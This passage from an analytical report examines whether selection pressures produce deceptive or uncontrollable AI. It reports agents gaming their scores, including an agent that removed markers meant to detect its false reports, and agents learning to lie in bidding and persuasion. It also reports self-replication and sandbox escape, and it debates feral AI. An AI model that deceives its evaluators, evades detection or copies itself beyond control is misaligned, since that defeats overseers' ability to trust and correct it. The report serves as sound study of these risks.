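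Without an upper limit on fitness, the guarantee fails. A new program can be so fit that it crowds out all earlier ones, even though most of its offspring are useless. If that keeps happening, a large share of the population can have very low fitness at any time. Even with a limit, high fitness doesn't guarantee a good outcome for people. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, even a tiny and shrinking share of bad programs may be too large.

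### Why capability and deception can rise together

Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one that a program earns through real capability and one that it earns by deceiving its evaluators:

f = f(capability) + f(deception)

He assumes that a program can have any amount of either, and that deceptive programs are as good as others at designing capable successors. Under locking and bounded fitness, both parts then converge to their highest reachable values.

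Suppose capability can add at most 3 to a program's fitness and deception at most 2. The most capable honest program has a fitness of 3, but an equally capable deceiver has 5. If both copy themselves exactly, the ratio of the deceiver's descendants to the honest program's grows by a factor of (5/3)^10, or about 165, in ten generations. Making the honest program more capable doesn't help if the deceiver can become equally capable.

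The result depends on adding the two parts. If evaluators gave no computing to any program they caught lying, deception could lower fitness, and the best combination might contain none. Deception might also take effort away from real work. So the model supports the claim that selection will produce both capability and deception if deception adds to the fitness that comes from capability.

Harris concludes that it may help to base reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Programs could still find ways to score well without doing what people want, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators, because programs would gain nothing by it.

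The drawback of this recommendation is that many of the things people want from an AI system, including honesty, are hard to measure with a computing task. It also shifts the problem to automated tests as much as it solves it, because a program that fools a test misleads everyone who relies on the score.

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or react to what people do, and they can't change how they design successors in response to the state of the population. The model also rules out merging code from different lineages, which the agents in *Group-Evolving Agents* can do by learning from each other's changes. The theorems describe what happens after unlimited time, and nobody has measured η for a real system.

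### Evolved systems that gamed their scores

Evolved systems have long earned high automated scores without doing what their designers wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, collects many researchers' anecdotes of this. When Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures and rewarded them for speed, some grew tall and fell over, which briefly moved them very fast. In another case, a system that evolved repairs for faulty software had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so one evolved version passed by returning an empty list.

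The case closest to deception comes from Avida, a world of self-copying programs. To stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, Charles Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster there than its parent did. After a while, copying speeds rose anyway. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the inputs that marked the test environment. When Ofria made the test inputs look like the normal ones, programs evolved that used their speed-raising abilities only some of the time, at random, so some passed the test.

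These programs were only a few dozen instructions long and had no awareness of being tested. Removing the ones that revealed their speed in the test was enough to produce this behavior. All three cases involved real inheritance and selection. However, researchers remembered these anecdotes because they were striking, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often evolved systems game their scores. Reinforcement learning leads to similar tricks, as in hide-and-seek.

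The Darwin Gödel Machine shows the same problem in agents built on language models. Sakana AI reported that an agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that it had passed tests it had never run. The agent then read the log and continued as if its changes worked. In a separate run aimed at reducing such false reports, the researchers used special markers in the agent's output to detect them. One descendant removed the markers, against its instructions, so the detector found no false reports and gave it a high score.

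Language models often invent results, so the fake logs may have had nothing to do with selection. But removing the markers was an inherited code change that raised the score, which is what the loop selects for. The experimenters noticed it because they could trace each change through the agent's ancestry. The score came from a program rather than a person, so the case supports Harris's warning that objective criteria leave room for gaming.

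### Training on the messages that win

Companies could apply a milder form of selection without evolving any agents, by training a model on whichever of its messages customers prefer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this for sales pitches, election campaigns and social media posts, using a Qwen model and a Llama model with eight billion weights each. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. They then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

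GPT-4o checked the messages that each model wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table gives the percentage it flagged for each problem.

| Problem | Qwen: before | Qwen: winners only | Qwen: with reasons | Llama: before | Llama: winners only | Llama: with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
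| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

The rates rose in nine of the ten pairings of model and problem, even though the prompts instructed the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter in the second version. In one sales pitch, the trained Qwen or Llama model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the reported figure was at least 78.

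Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The study's most quoted figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The study's summary also pairs gains with harms from different models or training methods. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained on winners only, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama trained with reasons. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

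Winning and lying are also less closely linked than the title suggests. Training Qwen only on winning messages raised its sales win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but its misrepresentation rose by more than 50%. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning itself. The gains seem to carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

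This was real selection, but among messages. Only the winning messages shaped the model's weights, so later messages inherited something from them. No agent competed to be copied, and the process ran for only one round of training.

### Agents that adapt without being selected

Several other studies use "evolving" to describe a single agent that changes with experience. They are relevant because an agent that learns to lie is a problem however it learned. But the Price equation's first term requires a population whose members leave different numbers of descendants, and these experiments don't have one.

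*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) put language models into 50 bidding contests. Two agents competed for a client's contract in each contest, and each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who knew the truth. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

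The table shows the results when nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive and their reflection had no set direction.

| Model | Bids won, before → after | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
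| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |

The agents were already saying something false in at least 84% of sessions when the experiment began, and they did so more often within a session as the experiment went on. Their notes suggest that much of this was deliberate. In 80% of turns, Gemini explicitly chose deception in its reflections. The extra lies may not be what won the contracts, though, because the rewritten instructions could also have made the bids more persuasive in honest ways.

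Another version of the experiment makes that more likely. When the reflection aimed at honesty, Gemini won every bid and made false claims in only about 40% of turns. That result is hard to reconcile with "deception intensity", which Ying and colleagues define as the number of separate false claims per session. It was 5.3 or more for Gemini and Kimi under honest guidance, up from about 3.7 with no guidance. They interpret the rise as greater rhetorical effort, but by their own definition it means more false claims.

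Deceptive instructions transferred better to new contests than honest ones. After learning in one contest, Gemini and Qwen won all nine new contests with deceptive instructions, while Qwen won 67% with honest ones. Honest instructions also helped, since agents that hadn't revised their instructions won 11% to 22%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in game theory means one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Testing this claim would require adding a few honest agents to a mostly deceptive population and following it over many generations, so one agent revising its prompt once can't establish it.

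*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied longer histories. In one experiment, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone, which reduced their reward by 0.2, or with a coding tool, which reduced it by 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using on an easy problem only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points, compared with 10 on a hard one. The agents saw a growing record of easy problems before they tried the hard ones. Two versions of the Qwen model had extra training to use the tool, one with GRPO and one with DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

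| Model | Tool use on hard problems, at first → after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The extra training helped at first, but its effect on tool use later disappeared or nearly disappeared. Han and colleagues describe the change as a shift to self-interested behaviour. It looks more like the agents learned the wrong lesson from easy problems, since the tool was often worth its price on hard ones.

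In their second experiment, eight agents could collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore paid on average only if it was more likely to succeed than fail. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion spread over three rounds. In one run, it went from five agents to seven to all eight, even though they had been trained with GRPO not to collude. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero.

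This comes closer to evolution, because behaviour spread from agent to agent, and Lewontin's principles allow inheritance through culture. But all eight agents stayed in the game regardless of what they earned, and each read the full record and decided for itself. In a third experiment, on bargaining, DPO kept agents from often violating their assigned roles throughout, so the effects of training don't always fade.

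*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an agent changes its model's weights, its memory, its tools or its workflow. In the paper's clearest result, which concerns memory, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

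A page of advice on solving programming tasks may have been enough to make every request look like a task to solve, even if none of the notes recommended anything harmful. The weights hadn't changed, so removing the notes should restore the refusals.

Changes to the weights are harder to undo. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets its own programming problems, and found that all of them did worse on standard safety tests than before the training. Safety drifted downwards over a run of 200 training steps. The training rewarded neither safe nor unsafe answers, so nothing kept the safe behaviour in place.

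Agents can also learn shortcuts from records of their own past actions. Shao and colleagues gave models invented histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action with the best past ratings over the one that served the user's interests. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good ratings before. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage this mistake, so the 60% figure measures how susceptible the models are to such histories and doesn't estimate how often they arise.

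### Do selected learners share the goal they were selected for?

So far the unwanted products have been behaviours, but selection might also produce agents with unwanted goals. That would matter more, because an agent can pursue a goal in situations its designers never tested. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues made this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), with humans as the main example. Although natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, it produced people who want food, sex, comfort and status rather than as many descendants as possible. Pursuing these things used to go along with having descendants, but many people now use contraception.

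The Price equation explains how this can happen. Suppose all the food in a simulated world is red, and some agents seek food while others seek red things. Both eat equally well and leave equally many descendants, so the covariance between goal and fitness is zero and selection favors neither. The difference would matter only if red poison were added to the world, and by then the red-seekers might be widespread.

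Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, has replied that evolution is a poor guide to how neural networks learn. Selection acts on genomes, which don't contain a person's values. A genome builds a brain with built-in rewards, and the person then learns what to value over a lifetime, during which selection can't change what they learn. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behaviour after every batch of examples. On Pope's view, training a network is more like a brain learning within one lifetime, and people do tend to value the things that have rewarded them.

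He makes a similar point about new environments. People today love ice cream because they tasted it and found it rewarding, not because an ancient goal went wrong when the world changed. The lesson for AI would then be the fairly ordinary one that developers shouldn't reward a system for things they don't want it to do.

Pope was writing about gradient training, which some of this report's methods resemble more closely than others. His reply applies almost unchanged to evolution strategies, because they also don't build a learner and then leave it alone for a lifetime.

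Population-based training can come closer to natural evolution. In the Capture the Flag experiment, selection tuned the rewards that the agents learned from, so an agent could learn to want flags for their own sake, much as people want sugar. But agents passed on what they had learned along with their rewards, while children don't inherit their parents' memories. Another difference is that researchers can read the evolved rewards, which are a list of numbers.

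Ackley and Littman's artificial world is the closest match to Hubinger and colleagues' argument. Once the agents in it approached food from birth, selection stopped preserving their inborn liking for food. An inherited goal could therefore drift away from fitness when behaviour no longer depended on it, even when nobody changed the environment.

Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are harder to classify. They select the code around a language model whose weights stay fixed, so any goals the agent has come mostly from the model's training and from prompts that people can read. If later versions also trained new models, as Zhang and colleagues imagine, selection would act on the process that makes learners, and Pope's reply would be much weaker.

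The analogy with evolution is strongest when an outer process shapes a learner and can't correct what it learns later. That process can use gradients as well as selection. For example, gradient-based reinforcement learning produced AdA, which kept learning in its memory after its weights were fixed.

Pope's reply also doesn't address the red food example. A network trained by gradient descent in that world would get the same reward for seeking food as for seeking red things, so the training couldn't determine which goal it learned. Frequent correction helps only when the two goals lead to different behaviour during training. Researchers would have to put an agent in a world where some of the food is green to find out which goal it has.

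## Could AI populations evolve against human interests?

Every experiment so far took place where researchers could stop it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that selection also acts on the AI industry as a whole, which no single person or company can stop.

### Competition between developers

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build agents that aren't.

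He argues for the first premise by applying Lewontin's conditions, which AI agents can meet without copying themselves. Agents vary because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different purposes. They inherit traits because developers modify old agents, imitate rivals and reuse training data. They spread at different rates because people copy the agents that work well and drop the rest.

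Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that helps an agent spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. Males that cared for all cubs would have fewer of their own, so genes for this kindness would become rarer.

He expects something similar in business. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent has every option the first one has, plus illegal ones it can use when it is unlikely to be caught. If it earns more, other companies will copy it. Or suppose a company can easily switch off one agent, while another has become part of so many daily operations that removing it would be expensive. The second will probably last longer, even though nobody chose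 it for being hard to remove.

Competition can also weaken human supervision. In Hendrycks's hypothetical story, people check an agent's work carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months or years, and stop checking. A company that once described each advertisement to its agent in detail now just asks for a new campaign. Eventually it gives the agent access to bank accounts and the power to hire people. Companies that resist handing over this much control lose business to their competitors.

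He argues from history that this is already happening. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Neural networks can do far more, but their developers understand much less about how they work. So developers have given up one kind of safety for performance.

That doesn't show that their systems have become more selfish. Hendrycks also uses the word very broadly. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish by his definition, and a successful accounting program might too. His conclusion is alarming only if selection favours agents that resist human control, and a product can succeed in the market without resisting it.

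### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, which produced meek, obedient animals. So we can't tell from Lewontin's conditions alone whether selection will produce selfishness or its opposite. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

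They borrow from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. AI development differs from typical evolution in the wild in several ways:

| | Wild animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where new variants come from | mostly small random changes | often large changes that engineers plan |
| Where inherited traits come from | one or two parents | any earlier system, including a competitor's |
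| What decides which variants spread | survival and mating | choices by developers, customers and regulators |

The last row matters most to Boudry and Friederich's argument. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. They consider AI systems domesticated so far, because GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild.

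A domesticated system can still be dangerous if its breeders want it to be. An army could breed AI weapons for lethality, much as some people have bred dogs to fight.

Competition might force developers to select traits that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. Legal settlements over the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which revealed security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it can fail in many more ways than a reactor and engineers understand it less well.

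The comparison also works only for dangers that customers can see. Customers hear about plane crashes, but they may keep paying for an agent that hides its mistakes. In El and Zou's simulated markets, training on the messages that customers preferred usually made misrepresentation slightly more common.

A selected agent might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent hiding selfish motives must already have them, so selection can't explain where they came from. The programs in Avida are a counterexample, because they evolved to hide their copying speed from Ofria's test without having any motives. However, they were more like feral animals that someone was trying to cull than like dogs in a kennel, because they were already copying themselves without his help.

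Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger to human societies if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

### The exchange of 2026

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control, as it did inside Tierra.

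They find the breeder scenario less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping. But according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, selecting AI systems for intelligence would make them more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape human control. The centre, where Szathmáry works, adds that danger doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates the mammals it infects.

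Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects for escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose ten of a million copies of a rogue program have an inherited ability to hide. A scanner deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hiders, which raises the hiders' share of the population from 0.001% to about 0.5%. If the survivors then multiply at equal rates, the hiders keep that larger share as the population recovers.

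| Scans so far | Share of copies that can hide |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Each scan multiplies the ratio of hiders to ordinary copies by 500. A much worse scanner, which deleted half of the ordinary copies and a quarter of the hiders, would multiply it by only 1.5.

But the better scanner also leaves only about 1,000 of the million copies after its first pass. If none of them could hide, the population would have to grow a thousandfold before the next scan to recover. Imperfect control can therefore wipe out a population, provided that no resistant variant appears first. Such eradication is rare with living things. Boudry notes that smallpox is the only infectious disease people have eradicated.

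Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay he later condensed into a letter to PNAS. He argues that people still set the goals of selection, that selection by many breeders with different tastes still isn't blind, and that defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades. But he thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or because someone releases them. He also supports measures against self-replicating AI, so he mainly disputes how near and how severe the danger is.

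The answer came in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, begin with the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, they want policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. They also make four more specific points:

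- As AI systems become more complex, breeders will be able to judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. A trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse.
- Deception gives an AI system leverage over people, however the deception arose. The system could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation.
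- AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, in one case without an explicit instruction to do so. This isn't a result of evolution, but it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.
- Their April paper had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry had objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, which AI systems lack. They reply that they meant something else: people knew the routes by which such diseases arise and could have regulated them more strictly.

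Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that the precautionary principle leaves out the benefits lost by giving up a technology. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which led to more air pollution from fossil fuels. He accepts that a narrower principle might be right for catastrophic and irreversible risks. He also doubts that anyone before 2020 had identified every way a new pandemic could start.

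The precautionary principle is a guide to acting under uncertainty, so it can't be used to estimate how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues also find it alarming that they and Hendrycks have "converging" intuitions, but they draw on his paper for part of their argument, so the agreement isn't independent evidence.

### Who controls reproduction?

Müller and colleagues cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development was getting closer to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the programming benchmarks that decide which agents reproduce. He is right about that system and about Hyperagents, which couldn't change their tasks or scoring, so both are breeder scenarios. But setting the test didn't give the researchers full control of the outcome. One agent removed the markers that were supposed to reveal its false reports.

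Open-weight models are a harder case because anyone can copy and modify their published weights. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, says that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. Developers can't repair a copy that runs on someone else's computer. The institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones at the time.

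Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, say that selection on AI looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement or for evading filters, and an adversary may select for the ability to attack. Boudry answers that medieval farmers also bred crops without a central plan. He adds that breeders with many aims are less likely to end up with one selfish type of AI, just as dog breeders produced many kinds of dog.

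But a selection pressure that all breeders share persists even when their other aims differ. Hendrycks's agent that is expensive to switch off could last longer in a bank, a hospital or a criminal gang, whatever else each selects for. The trait could spread without anyone intending it, even if people made every decision. Darwin called a similar process in farming "unconscious selection", as Boudry and Friederich mention.

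Researchers could look for this effect by tracing the descendants of open-weight models over several years. If versions that are harder to remove or correct left more descendants across many kinds of users, Boudry's comparison with farming would be much less comforting. If they didn't, Müller and colleagues would have less reason to call the process ecology. A lineage that kept spreading after people stopped copying it would be even clearer evidence against Boudry.

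### Does more intelligence mean less control?

Boudry gives the example of chess programs. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and programs that easily beat grandmasters are no harder to control than the early ones. In his view, a drive to dominate doesn't appear automatically as ability grows. Someone has to program it, or it has to evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection.

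A chess program is a poor model for a general-purpose agent, however, because nothing it learns about chess would help it escape. An agent that gets better at programming and using computers also gets better at skills it would need to spread. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that language models could break into vulnerable computers and set up working copies of a model there, with success rates of 6% for Claude Opus 4 and 81% for the later Opus 4.6. This supports Müller and colleagues' claim that capability and the ability to escape are linked, but it doesn't show that more capable models are more inclined to escape without being asked.

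Boudry thinks that current models have no such inclination. He explains their apparent deception as imitation of the human writing they trained on, and says that deceiving people does not help a model reproduce. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it, so selection works against the behaviour.

Retraining directly selects against only the misbehaviour that developers notice. Boudry replies that nearly all breeding had the same limitation, since farmers knew nothing about genes. Boudry and Friederich also mention that potato varieties sometimes unexpectedly turned poisonous. Unlike a potato, however, an AI system may be able to behave differently when it is being tested.

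The AI Security Institute confirmed that models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models that reasoned about doing so unprompted, and found none. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed a model that deliberately underperformed without saying so.

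A better experiment would select agents for capability over many generations while separately measuring how well people can correct and stop them. Researchers would have to keep the control tests out of the selection, or the agents could evolve to pass them. If control stayed as good while capability rose, Müller and colleagues would have to drop or weaken their claim that capability and control are linked. Boudry has said that a truly Darwinian case would require inherited deceptiveness that makes agents outcompete honest ones over many generations. Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment was far too short to show that.

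### How close is the ecosystem scenario?

The AI Security Institute tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing identity checks at a bank or buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The institute notes that the tasks are simplified and that, in the real world, a model would have to complete many of them in a row without anyone noticing. The models did best at the early steps, getting money and computing power, but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. The institute therefore judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

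Air and colleagues' May 2026 results suggest that models have since improved at installing copies. The researchers also found that a copy, once installed, could repeat the process on a new target. But the targets were vulnerable computers, and Opus 4.6 copied the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than its own. The result is more worrying for models that anyone can download than for those whose developers keep the weights secret.

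Such copies would spread if each left more than one successor on average, as in an epidemic. Suppose each copy gets five attempts before someone deletes it. If 15% of attempts succeed, it leaves 0.75 successors on average, and 1,000 copies shrink to about three in 20 generations. If 25% succeed, it leaves 1.25, and 1,000 copies grow to about 87,000. A modest improvement in skill can therefore make a shrinking population grow, and better defences can do the reverse. Nobody knows the real numbers, and success rates measured against vulnerable targets probably overstate how often attempts would succeed in the real world.

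For agents that spread to evolve, their copies would also have to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed that agents can rewrite their own code and often still work afterwards, so inherited variation is possible. An ecosystem scenario would need the same agents to both spread and rewrite themselves outside a laboratory for many generations.

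A reader commenting on Boudry's reply thought that the distinction between domesticated and feral had already broken down. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. This serious failure of control makes accidental release easier to imagine, but the ecosystem scenario would also require the agents to leave varied descendants that kept reproducing without human help.

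If AI systems went feral, Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping the defenders. However, Boudry and Friederich list computer viruses as only a marginal case of natural selection because most don't mutate. Success in containing them is therefore weak evidence that we could contain programs that evolve. An AI agent could also invent a new way into computer systems when the old one stopped working. But a large language model needs expensive processors, which should make its copies easier to find than a virus that can run on any laptop.

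Boudry also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, because they usually need them alive. For now, AI systems also depend on people, who run power stations and make chips. Hendrycks expects that dependence to end eventually. Boudry acknowledges that people wiped out several species of large animals, but he thinks feral AI systems would face domesticated ones as well as people.

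Boudry would have the clearest reason to change his mind if someone found self-copying agents in the wild that had inherited changes and recovered after attempts to delete them. An earlier warning would be models that could install copies on well-defended networks and keep them running for months. If much more capable models kept failing at this, Müller and colleagues would have reason to think the danger is further off. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable thresholds between the two scenarios, so that regulators could act before a feral population appears.

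## What safeguards have been proposed, and what would they cost?

Thresholds would help regulators decide when to step in, but developers also have to keep an evolving system safe while it runs. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) explain why this is hard in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. People run an open-ended search because it may find things nobody would have thought of, which also means nobody can check its results in advance.

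### Control and creativity

The designer of an open-ended search influences the results only indirectly. Someone training an image classifier can reward accuracy, but a designer who wants general intelligence from an open-ended search sets up a world and some incentives and hopes that intelligence will be among the products. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this designer to the regulator of an economy.

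Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension with two societies that are trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The second society would probably make much less progress, but the first might publish a better way to make biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know where a search should fall between these extremes and say they offer few confident recommendations.

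The evidence from biology is mixed too. By choosing which animals reproduced, breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, so later selection can greatly reshape what an open-ended process has made. But people had no such control over the cane toads they released in Australia to solve one problem. The toads didn't solve it, and they caused ecological havoc.

Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether tight control is always the right aim. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for surviving and reproducing, yet people came to value justice, love and creativity. Designers might likewise want agents to outgrow the incentives of the search. But we approve of how people turned out because we judge by human values, and agents that outgrew their incentives might approve of a result we would hate.

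Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness to formalize the problem of prediction. If an observer gives an artifact a probability P, and the error is log₂(1/P), then an artifact with a probability of 1/8 has an error of 3, and one with a probability of 1/64 has an error of 6. Under the definition, an observer who stops learning, such as a safety inspector who approves a system today and then leaves, will always face later artifacts with a larger expected error.

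Safeguards can act on an evolutionary or open-ended process even when its products are unpredictable. Nobody can list every approved result in advance, but designers can still limit what the results can do. For example, nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, yet we can be sure that it won't send emails from a computer with no network connection.

Sheth and colleagues want companies to test their guardrails rigorously and to work with outside researchers and governments to assess social and catastrophic risks. They want policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. In their revised paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), they put more weight on timing and argue that this work must come before large-scale deployment. They also ask developers to settle the main trade-offs at the design stage, keep testing throughout a run,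 and stop a run early if it goes wrong.

They describe the main trade-off as an "impossible triangle": a system can't have full safety, speed and novelty at once, so it has to give up some of at least one. Drug discovery needs safety, so it has to go slowly, while a system that makes art can put novelty first. They support this with examples rather than a proof or measurements. A faster safety test could improve speed without reducing safety, so the triangle is better read as a warning that safeguards usually reduce speed or novelty than as a strict rule.

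Hughes and colleagues see less of a conflict. They call solving the safety problems a minimum specification for any open-ended system worth building, because people can't use a system they can't understand or steer. This argument is convincing for discoveries that nobody can understand, but it doesn't help with a recipe for a dangerous virus, which could be clear and useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

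### Limits on variation

One way to control an evolving system is to restrict which of its parts can change. The Hyperagents experiments included different restrictions, so their results give a rough idea of the downsides.

| Part of the system | Could agents edit it? | Effect of fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for improving agents | yes | paper review fell from 0.710 to 0.0, reward design from 0.372 to 0.213 |
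| Rule for choosing parents | not in the main experiments | no clear loss (0.532 fixed, 0.491 editable) |
| Language model, tasks and scoring | no | not measured |

How much is lost by keeping part of the system fixed depends heavily on the part. Keeping the improvement procedure fixed removed much of the benefit, although some of the loss in paper review came from agents that never learned the answer format. Keeping the rule for choosing parents fixed caused no detectable loss in the experiment. There also seems to be little to gain from letting agents edit their own scores, since that would be the easiest way to raise them.

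Zhang and colleagues also ran the agents' code in isolated software environments called containers, with limits on time, memory and computing. The agents had no general internet access, but could install common software from a local copy. The researchers hid the final test tasks from the agents, and they logged and published every prompt, tool call, code change and failure.

These precautions probably interfered little with this work, because programming exercises and simulated robots don't need the internet. They would interfere much more with an agent that had to run laboratory experiments or deal with customers. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare runs with and without the precautions, so their results don't show how much risk each one removed. Isolation can fail, as it did when agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Zhang and colleagues expect such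 safeguards to become strained, or even infeasible, as self-improving systems grow more capable.

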